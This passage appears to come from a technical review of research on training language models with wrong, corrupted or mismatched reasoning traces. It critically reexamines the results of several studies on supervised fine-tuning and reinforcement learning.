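These gains are large, but rewording made the text only slightly more predictable to the model. The text's *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 3%. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Rewording may also have changed how the answer was presented. In the printed example, only the reworded solution ends with the exact sentence that the prompt requires for the final answer, so some of the gain might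 come from learning to answer in the expected form.

Another check is to train a model on its own traces, which should be closer to its distribution than any other text. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% on MATH when trained on its own right-answer traces and 15% on its own wrong ones, compared with 23% and 19% for the larger teacher's right and wrong traces. Gemma had right-answer traces of its own for only 1,295 problems, which may explain the first gap. But it had 7,044 wrong traces of its own, and training on them still gave worse results than training on human solutions, so closeness to the model's distribution can't be the main reason here.

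In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a student model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on 5,000 coding examples from Anthropic's Fable 5, varying the traces but keeping the answers fixed. A generator trained to imitate Qwen-family traces wrote a new trace for each of Fable 5's answers. The student scored 68.3% and 59.5% on two coding benchmarks when trained on the new traces, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on Fable 5's own traces. Wang suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn from.

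This is weak evidence, because each result comes from one training run. The run on Fable 5's traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% on the first benchmark between two checkpoints and then recovered, so a final gap of four points could easily be chance. Real traces and answers from a larger Qwen model also gave only 47.0% and 24.6%, even though they were in the Qwen family's own style. Because the answers also differed in that comparison, it doesn't refute the idea, but a familiar style was not enough.

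### Valid steps inside wrong traces

The other proposed reason is that a trace with a wrong answer may consist mostly of valid steps, since a single slip can make the final answer wrong. This is the main confound in research on wrong traces. In the earlier example of fifteen-step traces with a 2% error rate per step, about 26% of traces contain an error, and those have only (15 × 0.02) / 0.26, or about 1.15, wrong steps on average. If every such trace ended in a wrong answer, 92% of the steps in the "wrong" training set would still be right.

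*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The problem shows a graph of the distance Sam has driven and asks for his average speed over five hours. The vertical axis is labeled 160 at a height of 8 units, so each unit stands for 20 miles, but the trace uses 40. This makes the total distance 320 miles instead of 160, and the speed 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Every calculation after the misreading is correct, so a model trained on this trace gets one bad example of reading a graph and many good examples of calculating a speed.

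Conversely, a trace can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, a student must choose a programme of four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. There are 9 possible programmes. One trace gets 9 by coincidence, because it counts the three programmes with both maths courses three times and leaves out those with only one. A model would learn a better method from another trace, which splits the problem into the correct cases but gets 15 because it counts 6 programmes instead of 3 in two of them.

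To see how common this is, Chandra and colleagues read 40 traces, ten with right answers and ten with wrong ones from each of two teachers. Six of the 20 right-answer traces had faulty reasoning, and 13 of the 20 wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. The sample is too small for precise rates, but it shows that whether the final answer is right is a poor guide to whether the steps are sound.

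They then had the teacher write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed trace divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, and later divides by the cube root of 4 to get 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such traces with traces that reached the right answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

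| Share of flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on MATH (%) | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerant of 25% flawed traces because it scored 18% with that mixture, about the same as with human solutions. But the model had scored 12% before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning without flawed traces added 11 points, so making a quarter of the traces flawed removed almost half of the gain. With only flawed traces, which were wrong throughout, it scored 8%, worse than with no fine-tuning. All the mixtures had a starting loss between 0.55 and 0.59, so they were about equally close to the model's distribution. The experiment is therefore the study's best evidence that the validity of the steps matters. Ordinary wrong-answer traces gave a much higher score of 19%, which would be expected if most of their steps were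 usable.

### Wrong traces and unfamiliar tasks

Tian and colleagues found the most surprising advantage of wrong traces, on tasks unlike the training problems. They collected Qwen3-8B's traces on maths problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, and fine-tuned five models on about 3,600 correct traces, about 3,600 wrong ones, or both sets together. The table shows average accuracy in percent on maths and on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

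| Model | Maths, right traces | Maths, wrong traces | General, before training | General, right traces | General, wrong traces | General, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
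| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

On the general tests, models trained on wrong maths traces scored an average of 12 points higher than models trained on right ones. On two other tests, about planning and medicine, they scored an average of 4 points higher. Training on both sets worked about as well on the general tests as training on wrong traces alone, so a developer could get nearly all of this gain by leaving the traces unfiltered.

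Tian and colleagues attribute the effect to the variety of the wrong traces, which they argue keeps the student from settling on a narrow solution template. They had another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, assign each wrong trace one of 22 error types. The loss also fell more slowly on wrong traces early in training. After training, the student was about 36% more uncertain about each token of its thoughts, measured by entropy, and wrote words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often. The researchers see this as a sign of wider exploration, but it could also simply result from training on less predictable text.

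A more serious problem is that, if Gemini's error labels are reliable, most of the "wrong" maths traces were not wrong. In their own error counts, Gemini attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 traces (71%) to errors in the evaluation system, meaning that either the answer key was wrong or the program had misread a correct answer.

The same comparison with traces for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, adds to this doubt. Gemini attributed the wrong marking to the evaluation system in only 23% of those traces, so many more of them contained real mistakes. Training on them gave a much smaller advantage over training on right traces, at 2 points on maths, and the two largest models did not benefit there. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the effect was larger in the one where fewer of the traces marked wrong contained real mistakes.

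Another possibility is that the two kinds of training text come from different problems. Traces that fail an automatic check may come from harder problems, or from problems whose answers take unusual forms. A student that has seen more forms of answer may adapt better to a multiple-choice test. Form certainly affects these scores. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give around 10%, so most of its responses must have failed because of their form. Reporting how often each trained model gave a readable answer would show how much of the 12 points comes from the form of the answers.

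Tian and colleagues also propose a training method, GLOW, that uses every trace without filtering. It gives each example the weight

w = α(1 − σ(βΔ)),

where Δ is how much the example's loss fell since the previous pass, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. Examples on which the model is making little progress count for more. Compared with ordinary training on both sets of maths traces, this raised Qwen2.5-7B from 52.7% to 55.2% on maths and from 65.6% to 67.3% on the general tests.

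### Traces from weaker teachers

If partly wrong traces are useful, a developer may not need a strong teacher. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen models on traces from smaller models of the same family. Unlike the students, the teachers had already had reinforcement learning on maths problems, which is expensive. For comparison, the researchers also trained the students directly by reinforcement learning. The figures are average accuracy in percent over five benchmarks.

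| Student and teacher | Before | All traces | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, from 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, from 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

Unfiltered traces, some right and some wrong, gave between 75% and 96% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Wrong-answer traces alone gave between 70% and 82%. The paper's headline figure of 94% refers to the smallest student on MATH, after training only on right answers. Without the filter, the figure for that case is 58%. The paper calculates both by comparing the student's score with the teacher's:

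(student after training − teacher) / (student after reinforcement learning − teacher).

Right answers therefore helped in all three pairs, though less than one might expect. Calling the teachers "weak" could also mislead, because the 7B and 14B teachers averaged 50.5% and 54.7%, well above their students' scores before training. Only the 1.5B teacher, at 30.9%, was about level with its student.

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, the form of the teacher's traces mattered more than the teacher's size. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning raised the smallest student to 71.2% on MATH, while a 32-billion-parameter teacher trained without it raised the same student to 67.2%. The paper concludes that structurally sound traces can teach reasoning even when their answers are wrong. But it sorted the traces only by final answer and did not measure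 how many steps were valid, so its results can't separate the benefit of sound structure from that of correct steps.

The other studies checked the steps to different degrees. Li and colleagues knew exactly what they had damaged in the altered traces, but judged the wrong-answer traces only by their answers. Chandra and colleagues read 40 traces and inspected the deliberately flawed ones by hand. Tian and colleagues had a model name one error for each trace, which doesn't show how many other steps were right. None measured the share of valid steps across a whole training set. Corrupting every step by a known rule, as other researchers have done with GSM8K traces, avoids this uncertainty.

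### Learning a procedure or drawing one out

Pretraining had already exposed these student models to a great deal of mathematics, so fine-tuning on the traces may have elicited a skill they already had. If so, the format explanation for invalid demonstrations in prompts would also apply to fine-tuning.

Several results fit this explanation. A few hundred examples were enough for large gains on GSM8K, while Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, gained almost nothing. Li and colleagues got similar results with LoRA, which makes simpler changes to the weights than full fine-tuning does. With 7,000 traces from QwQ, LoRA gave 40.0% on AIME, compared with 33.3% for full fine-tuning. LoRA had failed to teach self-correction on iGSM, but Qwen's general pretraining data may already have included corrections.

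Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with repeated attempts. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem from the models before fine-tuning, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The models needed between 2 and 16 attempts to match the accuracy of their fine-tuned versions. Models that gained little from repeated attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, also gained little from fine-tuning. The models could therefore already solve most of the additional problems they solved after fine-tuning, but only in some attempts.

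The students still learned something. In the repeated-attempts test, a checker with access to the answers picked out the right attempt. The fine-tuned model reached the same accuracy without that checker, so it must have become better at choosing an approach or at recognising a failed one. Its average response on AIME grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. The damage from shuffling also suggests that it learned how steps should follow each other, since shuffled traces would still have taught it to write long traces.

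A student that beats its teacher seems to be the clearest case of traces drawing out ability the student already had, but it is not conclusive. After training on right-answer traces from the 1.5B teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 60.2% to 79.0% on MATH, while the teacher scored 59.0%. But a student can also learn a better procedure than any single trace shows, as long as the teacher's mistakes vary. Havrilla and Iyer's small model learned perfect addition this way from traces with mostly wrong digits.

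Countdown is the best test here of a less familiar task. None of the three students solved any of Chandra and colleagues' problems without examples, and with four examples they solved between 6% and 16%. Students trained on wrong traces solved at most 21%, while those trained on right traces solved at least 34%. Correctness therefore made the most difference on the task where the students had the least existing skill for training to bring out. The comparison with maths is imperfect because a wrong Countdown trace never shows a combination of numbers that reaches the target, whereas a wrong maths trace can contain many useful steps. An experiment could separate the effect of a correct final answer from that of valid steps by pairing traces for an invented procedure that have equal shares of valid steps but different final answers.

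## Reinforcement learning that starts from flawed traces

Developers often fine-tune a model on traces only to prepare it for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning makes the model's successful traces more probable and its failed ones less so. It adds no new worked solutions, so the model can only build on what it already does some of the time. This makes it a useful test of whether flawed traces do lasting damage. If a model trained on wrong steps recovers, the traces did no lasting damage and may even have taught it something that its low score didn't reflect. A model that never recovers lacks something that rewards alone can't supply.

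A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each trace with the others for the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a higher A makes a trace more probable. If two of eight traces are right, A is 1.73 for each right trace and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts, while a model that is right 1% of the time has an 8% chance.

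Accuracy before reinforcement learning does not reliably predict accuracy after it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct in many different ways and found that the scores before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the scores after it. In another test, they compared eight training passes over the same traces with two. Eight passes gave a better score before reinforcement learning but a worse one after it.

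### One planted mistake per trace

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions containing planted mistakes. To make the mistakes realistic, they collected 601 wrong solutions from a trial run and sorted them by hand, finding that six types of error covered 93.5% of them. After fine-tuning, they applied GRPO using the original problems and correct answers.

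In one of their examples, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct trace doubles 6 to get 12 students with brown eyes, then multiplies 12 by 3/2 to get a class of 18.

| Planted mistake | Altered trace |
|---|---|
| Wrong result | 6 × 2 = 10.41722, then 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
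| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Wrong choice of number | 6 × 2 = 12, then 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Extra operation | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, then 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Missing operation | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 = 36 |

A program altered either the first or the last calculation in a trace and recalculated everything after it, which makes this propagating noise. Some training sets had wrong steps and a wrong answer, some had wrong steps and the right answer, and some had right steps and a wrong answer. The share of altered traces ranged from 10% to 100%. Six error types, two positions, three combinations of steps and answers, and ten shares made 360 flawed training sets, and one more set had only correct traces.

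The main scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces scored 43.61%, and average accuracy fell steadily to 13.80% as the share of altered traces rose to 100%. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces scored 60.71%, and the average at every level of corruption was within half a point of that. The largest gap between a model trained on a flawed set and the one trained on correct traces shrank from 43.57 points, when the flawed model got almost no answers right, to 1.83 points.

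Misra and colleagues call the data "severely corrupted", which describes the share of altered traces better than it describes the steps within them. Each altered trace has one planted mistake. The calculations before it are correct and the later ones still follow from it, so even a two-step trace keeps one sound step.

The scores before reinforcement learning also exaggerate the damage. They fell furthest for models trained on traces with right steps and wrong answers. Such a model may solve a problem correctly and then write a different number as its answer. Reinforcement learning would then only have to teach it to copy its last result into the answer.

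Mistakes in the first calculation did more harm than mistakes in the last, as in the experiments on two-step facts. Invented numbers did the least harm. This may be partly because the program drew them at random from 1 to 1,000, so no particular wrong number became likely, whereas swapping multiplication and division is a systematic error. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong results also varied at random and did more harm.

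Across all training sets, the correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning was close to zero. Misra and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning after fine-tuning isn't necessary for a good final result. That conclusion is reasonable for this setup, but the correlation adds little evidence for it, because nearly all the models trained on GSM8K finished at about 60%, so there was hardly any variation to predict.

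The researchers scored only final answers, so they can't tell whether the models unlearned the wrong steps. A model that writes wrong steps and then the right answer earns the full reward. On multi-step problems, a model this small probably needs good steps to get the answer right, but the iGSM models often reached correct answers through invalid traces. GSM8K solutions mark each calculation in a fixed notation, so a program could at least check the arithmetic.

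The recovery may also be limited to the kind of problem the model practised, since both the rewards and the test came from GSM8K. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning only partly restores the out-of-distribution accuracy that a model loses in fine-tuning.

### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues then replaced the GSM8K traces with very short ones. In a typical wrong example, the problem is 655 + 115, the one-line trace states that the sum is 26, and the final answer is 26. The correct version has the same layout but gives the correct sum. They fine-tuned models on 8 to 256 of these examples before applying GRPO.

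| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Problems solved afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 60.71 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30 |
| Correct sums, best result for any number of examples | 69.82 |

The striking result for eight wrong sums is the best of six results with wrong sums, and it is half a point below the best result with correct sums. The 60.93% for eight correct sums is unusual. Every other model trained on sums scored higher than all 361 models trained on GSM8K.

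The test has 1,319 problems, so chance in the scoring would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, and this one is over eight. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause. The researchers report no repeated runs, and a model may not fully learn the layout from only eight examples, in which case small differences at the start could grow during reinforcement learning. Several runs with each set of eight would show whether the gap persists. Without them, the data give no reason to think that wrong sums are better than correct ones.

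The advantage of sums over full solutions is better supported, because it appears in eleven of twelve models. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions narrows the range of approaches a model tries, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that repeated passes do harm. But the comparison changes the amount of training as well as its content. With the published settings of four passes in batches of four, eight sums take eight weight updates, while the GSM8K traces take about 7,000. Fine-tuning on eight GSM8K traces would separate the effect of amount from that of content.

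The 35% score without fine-tuning also needs careful interpretation. The original model solved 21.99% of problems in one attempt and would solve between 22% and 39% in two, so reinforcement learning alone may have added very little. The scoring program accepted only answers after a fixed marker, and the traces from this run were badly formatted, so some correct answers may not have counted. However, the model could usually find the answer, though unreliably. With 32 attempts per problem it solved 80.1%, less than ten points behind the fine-tuned models.

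### Form and function

Misra and colleagues interpret their results to mean that fine-tuning teaches *form*, the layout of a trace and its answer, while reinforcement learning teaches *function*, the reasoning that leads to the answer. Their evidence that fine-tuning teaches form is good, at least for this model. Eight false sums can't teach a model to solve word problems, but a model fine-tuned on them gained far more from reinforcement learning than one that wasn't.

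The second half is doubtful, because the model may have learned the reasoning before either stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers finished pretraining with a selection of texts meant to improve mathematical skill, including the GSM8K training problems. The model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, lists the same selection for the one-billion-parameter version. The model had therefore already trained on the problems that Misra and colleagues later used for reinforcement learning. The rewards may have made an existing skill reliable rather than led the model to discover how to reason. A better test would repeat the experiment on a model with no grade-school math problems in its pretraining data.

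Reinforcement learning can also change how a model lays out its solutions. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematical text that included three sets of solutions with recognisable layouts, two in program code and one in prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K with no fine-tuning in between. One model at first wrote 62% of its solutions in one code layout and 28% in the other. Within a single pass over the problems, it switched almost entirely to the less common layout. In another model, the switch to a single layout coincided with the largest gain in accuracy.

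The model didn't always choose the more accurate layout. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common layout in pretraining, the model settled on that layout, even though its solutions in the other one had been more accurate. It finished with a lower score.

Cai and colleagues, whose experiments with different numbers of detours were described earlier, applied reinforcement learning to Sudoku without fine-tuning the model first. A response earned 0.1 points for correct formatting and 0.9 for a right answer. The reward stayed at 0.1. The model had evidently learned the format from rewards alone, but it never learned to solve the puzzle. It couldn't solve any of the test boards before this training, so there were no correct solutions to reinforce.

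### Wrong solutions that check and backtrack

In Countdown, a correct layout is not enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored low at first, but after the same reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of Countdown problems and Llama about 30%. Two of the researchers, Kanishk Gandhi and Noah Goodman, had also worked on *Stream of Search*.

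They looked for four habits in the models' traces: checking a result, backtracking, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this caused the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen habits, and fine-tuned both models on 1,000 examples of each kind. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

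One training set had the same habits, but all its solutions failed to reach the target. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well when it had first trained on this set as when it had first trained on the set in which Claude had often succeeded. But without reinforcement learning, Chandra and colleagues' student models did much worse on Countdown after training on wrong traces than on right ones.

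Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than correctness, and their experiment supports this for final answers. But a failed Countdown attempt can consist entirely of sound steps, including rejecting results that miss the target. The experiment did not include false calculations or checks that accept wrong results, so it doesn't show that invalid steps are harmless. Wrong solutions in other fields may also contain mostly sound steps. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), language models graded samples of 10,000 wrong solutions from each dataset, and most had largely correct steps.

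Two control experiments tested whether the form of a trace helps without its content. One used fine-tuning examples with empty traces, and the other used placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real traces. After reinforcement learning, Llama scored 30% to 35%, about the same as without fine-tuning. Training on empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with, so reinforcement learning doesn't restore everything that fine-tuning removes.

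These controls seem to contradict the result with eight sums, which also contain no checking or backtracking. The tasks may explain the difference. A GSM8K problem usually needs a short, direct calculation, and OLMo had trained on many solutions of that kind. Countdown requires trying combinations and rejecting them, which Llama rarely did. If so, fine-tuning has to teach what the task needs and the model doesn't already do, perhaps a layout for GSM8K and a search procedure for Countdown. If "form" covers both, it includes much of what people usually mean by reasoning.

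Gandhi and colleagues also taught Llama the habits without Countdown examples. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions with thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning on Countdown. It improved only to a limited extent when the same amount of rewritten text showed few signs of the habits, so extra mathematics or a question-and-answer layout can't explain the gain.

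### Traces with no connection to the question

Cai and colleagues tested wrong traces and mismatched ones separately. To test the wrong ones, they collected traces from models already trained with reinforcement learning and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned a fresh Qwen2.5-3B on either the right or the wrong traces before a new round of reinforcement learning. On all but one of the tasks they compared, the wrong traces changed the results in the same direction as the right ones. When they tested a larger model on Countdown, the two kinds of traces led to scores of 37.5% and 40.5%.

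For the mismatched version, they took their best backtracking data and paired each problem with another problem's trace and answer. The traces kept their layout and backtracking, but reinforcement learning almost completely failed. On Countdown and Arc-1D, the models' reward barely rose in the first 60 to 80 updates and then stopped improving. One model wrote steps ending in 933, wrote that this matched the problem, and then gave a final answer that used 36 twice and left out the 23 that appeared in its first step.

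This is strong evidence against the idea that form alone is enough. The false sums in Misra and colleagues' examples still involve the numbers in the question, and their altered GSM8K traces follow the problem except at one point. A model trained on mismatched pairs learns to ignore the question, so it will rarely reach a right answer that reinforcement learning could reward. The amount of data may also matter, since thousands of mismatched traces can teach a model to ignore the question when eight would not. Swapping the traces among Misra and colleagues' eight sums would test this with little compute.

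### Practice in recovering from wrong beginnings

In all these experiments, the flawed traces come before reinforcement learning. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses flawed traces during reinforcement learning. A weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, writes wrong solutions to competition problems. During training, a stronger model receives a problem and the beginning of one of these solutions, and must continue from there to the right answer. Loss masking excludes the weak model's text from training.

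One problem is to find the sum of all possible enrolments between 150 and 200 at a school where the students divide into six equal sections when one is absent. The wrong beginning places 103 and 109 between 150 and 200, and ends by adding only 193 and 199. The stronger model starts again from the condition that the number is one more than a multiple of 6, finds all nine possibilities from 151 to 199, and gets the correct sum of 1,575. Unlike retry data, the text has no token marking the mistake, so the model has to find it.

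The share ρ of the wrong solution that the model sees depends on how often it recovers:

new ρ = ρ + 0.2 × (a − 0.75).

Here a is the share of 16 attempts that reach the right answer, and ρ stays between 0 and 0.5. If the model recovers in every attempt, the next beginning is longer by 5% of the wrong solution's length. If it recovers in half of them, the next beginning is shorter by the same amount. The problems therefore stay difficult as the model improves, and nobody has to write new ones.

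The table gives the average score for Qwen3-4B-Base on four sets of competition mathematics and one of general reasoning.

| Beginning of the training solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.6 |
| Correct, from the weak model | 36.6 |
| Random tokens | 40.5 |
| Wrong, from the model itself before training | 40.7 |
| Wrong, from the weak model | 42.2 |

With an eight-billion-parameter model, wrong beginnings raised the average from 43.0% to 44.9%, and correct ones lowered it to 39.6%. Xu and colleagues take the drop with correct beginnings as a sign that the gains come from learning to recover from errors. But a correct beginning also solves part of the problem, so the model gets less practice at starting a solution, which it must do alone in the test. Random tokens, which contain no reasoning error to correct, produced about a third of the gain. The model also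 wrote nearly twice as many tokens per response during training as with ordinary GRPO, so longer reasoning may explain some of the improvement.

The gains were larger on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The weak model takes the first few actions, and the stronger one has to finish the task. The success rate rose from 80.7% to 96.3% in familiar settings and from 79.9% to 88.1% in new ones. Recovery may be more useful here because wrong actions change the situation, and the model can't restart the task as it can a calculation.

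Flawed starts still hurt the models' performance after training. In a separate test on mathematics, Xu and colleagues started every attempt with the first fifth of a wrong solution from the weak model. This lowered the success rate by an average of 6.9 points over the whole run, compared with starting from nothing. After 1,000 training steps, the gap was still 3.9 points.
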